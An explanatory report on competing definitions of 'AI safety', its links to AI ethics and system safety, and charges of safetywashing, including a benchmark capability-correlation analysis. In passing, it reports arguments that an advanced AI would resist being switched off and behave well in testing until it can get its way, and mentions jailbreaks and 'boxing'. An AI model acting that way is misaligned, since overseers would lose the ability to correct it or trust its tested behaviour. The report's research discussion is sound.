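# The contested meaning of "AI safety" and charges of safetywashing

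## What people mean by "AI safety"

"AI safety" refers to a research field and an area of government policy that aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. The phrase came into use around 2011 among writers worried about machines more intelligent than people, and since 2023 it has appeared in the titles of international summits and government reports. People who use it disagree about what it means. Some mean preventing catastrophes, including human extinction. Others include every harm that AI does, and still others mean a set of methods that engineers developed for aircraft and chemical plants. The label also attracts money and goodwill, and critics accuse some who use it of "safetywashing", which means presenting something as a contribution to safety when it contributes little or nothing.

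People disagree about whether AI safety includes work on bias. Suppose a company trains a model on its past hiring decisions and uses it to rank job applicants. The model rates women lower because the managers who made those decisions did. A researcher works out how the bias gets in and finds a way to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, the work of 96 experts, suggests that this is AI safety research. According to Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, the report lists bias among the risks from malfunction, alongside loss of control over AI systems. But the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in the field often treat work on bias as marginal to AI safety or outside it. People can take that view and still think the bias is harmful, because the disagreement is about what the field covers. That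 scope affects what researchers read, whom they work with and whom governments call in as experts.

### How the term spread

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed the phrase "AI safety engineering" in 2011. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he argued against trying to build machines that make moral decisions. He challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove themselves safe even under "recursive self-improvement", in which a machine repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent.

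Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) argued in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* that a system far more intelligent than people would compete with them for matter and energy, and win, unless its goals specifically provided for human well-being. They thought rules of conduct would not constrain it, because it could find ways around them. One stopgap they discussed was "boxing", which meant keeping the system in sealed hardware and asking it only questions with a fixed set of answers that a person could check, such as which of two candidate cancer cures to test first.

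Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* concludes that "we should prioritize early research into aligning future AI systems with our interests". MIRI uses "alignment" fairly narrowly. In an account published by the Future of Life Institute, MIRI researchers describe alignment as the study of how to direct a powerful AI system towards a specific goal, and they treat the choice of goal as a separate question. The use of "AI safety" was never strict, though. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, collected failures of existing, narrow systems and called those safety failures too, though only moderately serious ones.

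In the same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applied the term to ordinary machine learning. It focused on accidents, which it defined as cases where a designer had some objective or task in mind, but the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results" (quoted in Raji and Dobbe, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, 2024). Its list of problems included harmful side effects, damage that a system does while it learns by trial and error, and the supervision of work that is too costly to check often. None of these problems requires a superhuman machine. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) also dealt with machine learning but moved the field back towards its origins, defining it "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", where "long-tail" roughly meant catastrophic.

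Dobbe dates the rise of "AI safety" in policy to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", which covers dangerous information, nefarious use and costly malfunctions. The report's list of risks also included labour markets, privacy and copyright, though the term was invented for concerns about superintelligence.

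### Three conceptions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reduce this variety to three conceptions and defend the broadest. On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. Only the project's aim matters, not the size or date of the harm or the researcher's methods. Their leading example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it fits imperfectly because it covers accidents, which exclude intended harms. The *International AI Safety Report* fits better because its definition covers misuse.

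On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety "exclusively or primarily concerns catastrophic harms from future AI systems". MIRI uses the term this way, as does *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), which describes the AI safety problem as being that sufficiently advanced systems may threaten the survival of the human species or permanently disempower it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but apply the Catastrophic Conception when they decide what counts as AI safety. In the philosophers' terms, the Safety Conception is these researchers' "manifest" concept, the one they take themselves to use, and the Catastrophic Conception is their "operative" concept, the one that actually guides them.

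On the Engineering Conception, work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI. Those methods are identifying hazards, estimating how likely each one is, and recommending ways to reduce the total risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini detect this view in Weidinger and colleagues (2023), who hope that an approach drawn from safety engineering will bring researchers on ethical and on extreme risks together. Most people who borrow from safety engineering claim only that AI developers should learn from it, and leave open whether doing so is what makes a piece of work AI safety. Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), use a different criterion, which is whether an improvement in safety goes beyond what greater capability brings by itself.

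### AI ethics

Much of the work that only some of these definitions count as AI safety comes from AI ethics, the research community concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency, privacy and power in the use of AI. Its researchers study algorithmic bias, misinformation, the use of artists' work without consent and the concentration of power in private hands. A good deal of this work aims to reduce harm, so it counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception whether or not the researchers use the phrase.

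Some of the community's questions have a different aim, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini place them outside AI safety, even on their broad definition. These questions concern legitimacy (who is entitled to exercise power through an AI system), transparency for its own sake (whether a person disadvantaged by an automated decision deserves an explanation, even if giving one prevents no future harm) and justice (what people already harmed are owed).

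AI ethics researchers also study predictable harms. Raji and Dobbe cite the lawsuit against Netflix over a public contest that improved its recommendations but exposed subscribers' private records. They also point to the poorly paid workers who label training data, some of it graphic. The people who impose these harms know about them, so it is more useful to ask who benefits and who is harmed than to call them accidents.

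### System safety and its quarrel with "alignment"

System safety is the engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole system in its setting, including people and organisations. Its best-known author is Nancy Leveson, an aeronautical engineer at MIT. Her *Safety-III* defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable losses as identified by the system stakeholders" and distinguishes it sharply from reliability. A gun works just as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but firing it away from yourself is safe only in the desert.

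In his response to the *International AI Safety Report*, Dobbe concludes that a model cannot be safe in isolation. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes software that predicts where crime will occur. Its makers can correct the bias they measure in its outputs, but police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will still make more arrests there, and those arrests become the data for the next model. A model that makes mistakes can also be used safely. Aviation copes with errors in weather models because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

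The idea that safety is a property of the system at least as much as of the model has spread beyond engineers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of more than 45 AI experts, describes growing recognition of it. The paper also limits the idea, because a system that someone deliberately tunes to do harm resembles a weapon and is likely to do harm in any setting.

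System safety engineers start from hazards instead of certifying models. Dobbe, following Leveson, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions in the environment. The analyst lists the states that the system must never be in, turns each into a constraint on design or operation, and gives someone the responsibility and information to enforce it. Dobbe applies this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk score. Nobody had included in the analysis what a false accusation would do to a family. If they had, Dobbe argues, one of the constraints would have been due process for people who disputed the verdict.

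The boundary is wide because accidents have many kinds of causes. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed at least 2,000 people, the government and the plant's owner blamed a worker who was washing pipes. But according to Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), managers had switched off the refrigeration unit to save money, raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, and cut the maintenance and operating staff in half. She concludes that, with the plant in that state, something else would have set off an accident if the pipe-washing had not.

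This background explains why writers in this tradition object when AI researchers equate safety with alignment. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) compares two definitions. Value alignment means that a system's goals and behaviour accord with human values. In engineering, a system requirement is something a system must do to satisfy someone's intent or needs. Alignment is therefore one kind of requirement, and a system can meet all its requirements and still hurt people. Safety analysis covers harm that could come from the intent itself, as well as from failures to carry it out. Developers who skip this analysis, in Khlaaf's words, "abdicate safety by equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent".

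The point is plainly right about alignment in MIRI's sense, because a system can be steered successfully toward a harmful goal. It is less decisive if "human values" already include not harming bystanders. Khlaaf answers that complex systems do unforeseen damage even when their specifications are well meant, so they need a separate risk assessment anyway. That seems enough to show that alignment cannot replace safety work, but not to support her further claim that alignment is not even a part of safety. The dispute continues over "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) examines the "alignment safety cases" made for the most advanced AI systems and finds that they depart significantly from the methods of safety-critical engineering.

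### Safety and security

Engineers commonly distinguish safety from security by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) reserve "safety" for avoiding unintended harm and "security" for withstanding deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with the example of sending a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, will reveal that noise has garbled the message. But an attacker can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a secret key to guard against tampering. Similarly, a driverless car may be safe in traffic but open to hackers, and a medical system may keep its data secure but be unsafe because of its biases.

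Other authors draw the line between safety and security differently. Khlaaf defines safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as protecting the system from the world. Leveson, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, counts intentional losses as safety matters, which makes security part of safety. The choice matters when people misuse AI, and Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

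### Five cases

The three conceptions classify research rather than incidents, so each case below stands for a study of that topic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss bias, power-seeking and legitimacy themselves. For the other cases, this report applies their definitions.

| Subject of the research | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model that rejects women | Yes: it aims to reduce a harm | No, or marginal: the harm is present and not catastrophic | Only if it uses methods such as hazard analysis |
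| A chatbot that gives weapon instructions | Yes: it aims to prevent a harm | Yes, if the weapon could kill on a large scale and the findings apply to future systems | Yes, if it identifies hazards or tests safeguards |
| A driverless car that hits a pedestrian | Yes: it aims to prevent a harm | No: the system exists already and the harm is local | Yes: accident analysis is standard safety engineering |
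| Whether artificial agents would seek power | Yes: it examines a possible source of harm in order to prevent it | Yes: this is a central question | No: it proceeds by philosophical argument |
| Who may legitimately make decisions with AI | No: it concerns the right to decide | No: catastrophe is not its subject | No: it is a question of political philosophy |

The chatbot example shows the difference between safety and security. If the user tricked the chatbot into getting past its filters, Lin and colleagues would call that a security failure. But by Khlaaf's test, the harm the instructions cause in the world is still a safety issue.

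In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but, as Raji and Dobbe report, rarely did. American accident investigators listed that weak oversight as a contributing factor and traced it to the company's "inadequate safety culture", which a researcher who studied only the vision software would have missed.

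The Engineering Conception excludes the philosophical paper because the paper argues from what agents in general would have reason to do and uses none of safety engineering's methods. This is an odd result, since the paper concerns a possible source of great harm. The conception would also exclude much of what Yampolskiy and Fox wrote under the title of safety engineering, because they too argued from what a superintelligence would have reason to do.

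The legitimacy study fails all three tests, though less clearly than the table suggests. Leveson defines safety in terms of losses that the stakeholders identify, so somebody has to decide who the stakeholders are. Raji and Dobbe want the people affected to help set safety requirements, rather than leaving this to a small group of developers and entrepreneurs. A study of how to involve those people could be both political philosophy and safety engineering, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow that a piece of work may belong to more than one field.

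## Should "AI safety" cover every harm or mainly catastrophes?

People use "AI safety" in incompatible ways, so counting its uses cannot settle what it should mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead use conceptual engineering, a method for working out what a term ought to mean given the purposes it serves. They choose two purposes for a concept of AI safety: to explain what makes the field's central research programmes parts of one field, and to help reduce the harm AI does. They argue that the Safety Conception, which covers all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, serves both purposes better than its rivals.

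Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from the gap between the broad concept of AI safety that many researchers profess and the narrow one they apply. Wikipedia's article on AI safety contained both. It defined the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" but said it was particularly concerned with existential risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want practice to match the broad concept. AI companies would stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and research on bias and on catastrophe would appear at the same conferences. They oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, including "AGI safety".

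### What holds the field together

A philosophical paper on whether artificial agents would seek power has little in common with a technical paper on detecting unusual inputs, but the Safety Conception groups them together because both aim to prevent harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Catastrophic Conception explains this grouping less well, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. They also point out that different harms can share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. The Engineering Conception fails because it leaves out the paper on power-seeking. They conclude that any definition narrower than the Safety Conception would hide such connections, while any wider one would admit work with no common aim.

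A defender of the Catastrophic Conception can reply that a common aim unites the narrow field too, since someone may study a small model today in order to control a dangerous one later. The philosophers answer that this requires an extra premise, that lessons from present systems will carry over. On this view, if two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing AI safety. But the philosophers' own Safety Conception has the same feature, since it includes an experiment done to prevent harm and excludes an identical one done from curiosity. Its requirement is easier to meet because more researchers can honestly name some harm they hope to prevent.

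The answer to (A) also depends on which research is central. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666, added 117 by following citations from influential papers, and kept 383 after screening. They sorted the risks into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers in data, followed by a lack of monitoring. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers directly about extinction.

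Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worry that if existential risk is at the centre of the field, researchers who care about safety for other reasons may feel excluded, the public may think the field is only about extinction, and people who doubt the predictions may resist safety measures in general. Their review shows that much of the work on making AI safe has little to do with extinction, but it is weaker evidence about the community that calls itself AI safety. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data whose authors may never have used the term "AI safety". The search also ended in November 2023 and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of catastrophic risk.

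### Three imagined communities

To argue that AI safety should cover every harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and politicians consult its experts on the same basis. The second considers only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third considers only projects with recognisable engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first community to prevent the most harm, because the other two exclude some useful projects and experts. They add that a narrower definition would let companies talk about safety while ignoring whatever it left out.

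Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broad community largely because they describe it as picking the best projects from the whole list. Anyone who does that will do at least as well as someone who picks from part of the list. But real communities also follow fashion and money, and they favour results they can check. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. That would pull people in a real broad community towards present harms, even when a less certain project on future systems would prevent more harm. A field reserved for catastrophic risk could correct this mistake.

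The comparison also leaves out other fields. If AI ethics researchers work on bias while a narrow AI safety field works on catastrophes, we should compare a merged field with both of them combined. The merged field might still do better, since researchers could share insights and governments that call in "AI safety" experts would hear from more people. But those are empirical claims about research and politics, and comparing imagined communities cannot establish them.

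Some people fear that a broad field would neglect extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. They argue that a community that ranks work on merit would still put catastrophe work first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, but they suspect that it does not.

That suspicion shows how much the ranking depends on who does it. About eight billion people are alive. If AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, a project that removes a thousandth of that risk saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If the chance is one in a million, the same project saves eight. Two people who both rank purely on merit could therefore put this project at opposite ends of the list. The reply is logically sound, but it will not reassure anyone who expects the people ranking to get the probability badly wrong.

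### Do safety engineers hold the Engineering Conception?

Real examples of the engineering community are hard to find. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the Engineering Conception in Weidinger and colleagues, but that paper's phrase is "coordinate work", which one can do without excluding anyone. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's interpretation is not far-fetched, though, because Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, read Weidinger and colleagues as wanting safety science to absorb AI safety entirely.

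But writers who draw on system safety generally do not limit themselves to technical methods. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 paper, treats "normative deliberation and ongoing citizen participation" as requirements for safety. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* calls for people to negotiate safety criteria where they use a system, and for changes to institutions as well as models. The imagined engineers would ignore many such proposals.

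According to Fearnley and Habli, safety science commonly considers a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, take this approach. Injustice and existential risk are both recent additions to this list of harms. Although extinction may not seem a new kind of harm, since it would kill people, Fearnley and Habli point out that existential risk also includes humanity's loss of control over its own future.

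They call the expansion "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam coined for how words such as "bullying" come to cover milder and different cases. They see benefits in developers now having to specify which harms they mean when they argue that a system is safe, but also drawbacks, including disputes between factions. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to include "Pretty much all values under the sun".

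Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not examine a definition like this one, which restricts the kind of harm but not the method. Their general argument against restrictions would apply to it, but that argument relies on the same ideal ranking.

### The case for a separate field

*AI Safety and Neighboring Communities*, a 2022 guide for newcomers by the AI researcher Sam Bowman, takes the narrow view and describes AI safety as the project of preventing AI from ending civilisation. Bowman reported a consensus in the field that the danger could become concrete within about 4 to 25 years, with more than a 10% chance of extinction or something comparably bad. In May 2023, many leading researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could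 sign it and still accept the Safety Conception, because the statement concerns priorities and not the boundaries of a field.

Bowman also mentions that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, took up global catastrophes partly because so few other people worked on them. This argument has weakened. In March 2024, Albergotti reported "huge public and private investment" in AI safety in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*. But he meant safety in the wide sense, so extinction risk may still get only a small share.

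A better reason for a separate field is that some problems appear only in very capable systems. Bowman argues that a system pursuing almost any goal would have reason to prevent people from switching it off. It might also behave well in testing because it understands that it cannot yet get its way. A biased lending model does neither, so auditors can measure its decisions and correct them. The politics also differ, because American or European rules can do a lot about biased lending but cannot stop a dangerous project elsewhere, and they may hold back the most careful developers.

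Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly concede this when they write that harms from autonomous AI have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They use the point against the Engineering Conception, but it also limits their claim that many catastrophic risks are larger versions of familiar social harms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction, told Albergotti that preventing it and making bank loans fair are different problems, so they need different names. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, replied that research on safe algorithms had always been broad and that others were trying to narrow it. Yudkowsky has the stronger case about the phrase, which began with fears about superintelligence, but the 383 papers suggest that Nelson is right about the research.

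In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, David Krueger recalls that people worried about extinction broadened the term "AI safety" themselves around 2015. They wanted legitimacy, and including problems such as driverless car crashes helped them get it. They later promoted the term "existential safety" to counter the resulting dilution. Krueger was a founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute, where his fellow research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

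All this supports having a specialty with its own name and protected funding, but it does not show that bias is outside AI safety. Medicine has oncologists and still includes the treatment of broken bones.

### Power and justice

People concerned with AI ethics disagree about whether to join a broad AI safety field. In a 2023 *Science* article that Albergotti quotes, Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that AI safety should include ethics concerns. They wrote that companies and others use unchecked digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy, and that making AI safe also means protecting those values.

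Others distrust the label "AI safety". Chen, in *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, advises people who care about present harms to resist the label, because it could produce a bureaucracy that supports the endless taking of data instead of questioning it. Gebru and Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), argue that the movement to build artificial general intelligence centralises power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They trace the movement's ideas to eugenics and a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questions whether "TESCREAL" is an informative label, but the argument about accountability does not depend on that term.

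This distrust rests on the idea that power can be objectionable even when it does no harm. Suppose a private company's model set prison sentences with fewer errors than judges make. Even if nobody were worse off, citizens could still object that nobody had given the company the right to punish people. If "safety" became the only language for criticising AI, they would have to present that objection as a prediction of harm.

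Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave such questions outside AI safety, but they list the private concentration of power among the topics that clearly belong to it. So the field includes research on the damage concentrated power does, but not on what gives a company the right to that power. They add that AI safety researchers generally assume that an outcome is harmful and can be measured. Improving a model's score on a bias test therefore counts as AI safety, but questioning whether such tests can measure fairness may not.

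In the ideal broad community, politicians consult experts on AI safety only for their knowledge of preventing harm, so they might not hear from that critic. The philosophers can reasonably reply that governments should consult other fields too, but a defender of the narrow field can likewise say that governments should consult experts on bias.

### How divided the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, selected those that matched keywords from surveys of the two fields, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. They used the same keywords to label the remaining 6,442 papers, of which about 45% were purely safety, 46% purely ethics and 9.5% mixed.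 Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, whereas chance alone would produce about half because the two groups are similar in size.

The labels assume a definition of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller list "gender bias" as an ethics keyword, and their instructions to the language model give a study of biased hiring algorithms as an example of AI ethics. On the Safety Conception, that hiring study counts as AI safety. Roytburg and Miller measured how often people who write about different topics coauthor papers.

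The divide is also less stark than the headline figure of 83.1% suggests. About 51% of authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists. The 83.1% follows exactly from the separate figures for safety researchers (73.5%) and ethics researchers (68.2%) if these mixed authors were left out or assigned to one side. Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. Such chains connected 16.9% of pairs with one author from each community, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

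Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at how each side writes about the other. They collected 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, and distinguished four ways of handling the divide:

- **Radical confrontation:** trying to discredit the other side.
- **Disengagement:** refusing to engage with its arguments.
- **Compartmentalized coexistence:** acknowledging it while pursuing a separate agenda.
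- **Critical bridging:** setting out disagreements and looking for work to do together.

A language model scored the papers, and 95.4% came out as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 showed coexistence, 59 bridging and 32 confrontation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper also gets that label if its authors simply have little to say about the other field, so the 95.4% doesn't measure how many refused to engage. A paper about noisy data, for example, has no particular reason to discuss AI ethics.

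They recommend working together on shared "bridging problems" without first merging the communities or reconciling their values. One such problem is that safeguards can conflict. They cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech made language models biased against marginalised groups. A team that tested only for toxicity would have recorded an improvement. This finding supports integration better than any figure on co-authorship, because it is an example of a harm that specialists working apart could miss.

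Co-authorship cannot show which definition is right, because supporters of a merged field will see barriers that keep useful ideas apart, while supporters of a separate one will see specialists working on different problems. Choosing between these readings would require comparing what mixed and unmixed teams achieve, which none of these authors did.

The figures do matter for purpose (B), which assumes that people's concept of a field influences how they organise research. If Krueger is right that "AI safety" widened around 2015, the wider meaning had not brought the communities together by the 2020s. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that people had changed only the concept they claimed to hold. In that case a new definition will achieve little unless conferences, employers and funders also change what they do, which they can do without agreeing on a definition. Kirk-Giannini and Krueger,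 with twelve others, wrote a joint plan for such work, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*.

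## Safetywashing and what safety benchmarks measure

Under the Safety Conception, a project can count as AI safety without making anything safer. The charge of safetywashing is about what the work actually contributes.

In *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, Scholl (2022) modelled the word "safetywashing" on "greenwashing". His example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. He expected people in AI to do something similar as money and attention flowed into alignment research. He wrote that one new company was training language models to operate other software and calling this the "safest path to general intelligence". The word may be older than the post, as a reader commented under it that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018.

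People now use "safetywashing" to make two charges. One is that a company misstates how safe its products are or how much it cares about safety. *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, 2023) is mainly about this charge. The other is that researchers present work as safety research when it mainly makes models more capable. Neither charge requires an intent to deceive. Scholl noted that some people who put up hotel signs asking guests to reuse towels earnestly care about the environment, and a researcher can be just as sincere about a project that does nothing for safety.

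Both charges depend on what counts as safety, whereas critics of greenwashing can at least measure a company's emissions. Vaintrob lists conflating safety with other desirable qualities in an AI system as a tactic of safetywashing. A company that reports a reduction in bias as a safety improvement may be guilty of this on the Catastrophic Conception, but on the Safety Conception it is describing its work correctly.

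In *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same title as Scholl's post, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to make the charge against research measurable. They use "differential safety progress" to mean improvement beyond what greater capability brings. Researchers usually demonstrate progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. If the score on a safety benchmark goes up whenever a developer trains a bigger model, the developer can report progress on safety without doing any safety work. The benchmark may then lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

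### How the test worked

Ren and colleagues first needed a single number for each model's general ability. They ran 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, which covered areas such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. They put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

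They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights, its capabilities score is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂. This sum, the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variance in the table, because models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others. Scores ranged from −7.56, for a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

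Next they ran the models on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. This correlation compares only the order in which the two scores rank the models. It is 100% if the orders are identical, −100% if they are reversed, and near zero if they are unrelated. They called this figure the capabilities correlation and treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

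| What the model has to do | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Give answers that a judging model, standing in for people, prefers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognise what everyday morality requires | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoid common misconceptions | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% |
| Answer graduate-level science questions, which researchers use to study the supervision of superhuman systems | GPQA | 77.7% |
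| Understand sentences that people wrote to fool earlier models | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Treat groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Refuse harmful requests despite a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get past safeguards | HarmBench (three kinds of attack) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoid repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack knowledge that would help someone make weapons or attack computers | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

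About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A benchmark's topic did not reliably predict its correlation. ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, had a correlation of 82.2%, but MACHIAVELLI, which tests how a model behaves in text adventure games, had one of −49.9%. Scoring rules also affected the correlation. When models answered the TruthfulQA questions in their own words, the correlation was only 32.8% for truthfulness alone, since a model could score well by declining to comment. It rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative.

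Ren and colleagues say that their analysis generally changes little for base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. The exception is jailbreak results, whose correlations with capabilities ranged from −61.5% to −79.2% among base models, probably because more capable models are better at carrying out harmful requests and base models have had little training in refusing them. The much weaker correlations among chat models therefore seem to reflect what developers did to those models as well as what the benchmark measures.

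### An example: the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. This matters for safety because people need to know when to rely on an answer. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in its answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

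Suppose Model A is right 60% of the time and assigns each answer 60% confidence. Its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Model B is right 90% of the time and assigns each answer 100% confidence, so its score is 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 1² = 0.10. Model B gets the better score even though it is overconfident and Model A is perfectly calibrated.

This happens because the Brier score adds two quantities together. For a model that always states the same confidence:

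Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the term (confidence − accuracy)² measures calibration. It is 0 for Model A and 0.01 for Model B. The rest of the score depends on accuracy alone and is 0.24 for Model A and 0.09 for Model B. The root mean square calibration error leaves out the accuracy term, so it is 0 for Model A and 0.1 for Model B.

Ren and colleagues found the same effect in real models. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, the chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy, compared with 20.1% for root mean square calibration error. But on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the correlation for calibration error was 47.9%, above the 40% line that Ren and colleagues had set.

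The Brier score can still be useful for comparing ways to calibrate a single model, because the model's accuracy stays roughly the same. But Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would use it only for that. They argue that once a benchmark is popular, people are under pressure to raise the score in whatever way is easiest, including by training a more capable model.

### What Ren and colleagues conclude

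They describe three sources of safetywashing. People assume that work is about safety because it comes from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher. Companies want to appear responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. And researchers describe their work as safety to appeal to grantmakers.

Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation, and that researchers design benchmarks with low correlations. They say developers should claim to have improved safety only if they have made differential progress. They also propose defining AI safety, within machine learning, as "clearly delineated research goals that are empirically separable from generic capabilities advancements".

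The companion post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind this. Developers will make models more capable anyway, so problems that capability solves will shrink without help from safety researchers. The post argues that safety researchers should therefore work on the problems that will remain.

### Does a high correlation show safetywashing?

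A safety benchmark can correlate highly with capability because it measures little else, or because the safety property improves as models become more capable. Suppose a larger medical model recommends dangerous doses half as often as a smaller one. A company could truthfully say that the larger model is safer for patients, and would be safetywashing only if it presented the improvement as the result of special safety work. The larger model's remaining errors could still be unacceptable, since a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how safe the best model is.

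The argument about where to direct research is stronger, but it depends on timing. If hospitals are using the smaller model now, a better one arriving in two years does little to help them in the meantime.

A benchmark with a negative capabilities correlation can still measure capability. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help an attacker, and Ren and colleagues reverse the score so that ignorance counts as safe. Its correlation of −87.5% therefore means that it tracks capability at least as closely as GPQA does, but a developer can't improve the reversed score just by training a larger model. The capabilities correlation is thus a good test of whether scaling alone could be mistaken for safety progress, but a low or negative value doesn't establish that a benchmark measures something other than capability. On WMDP, weak models can look safe just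 because they know very little.

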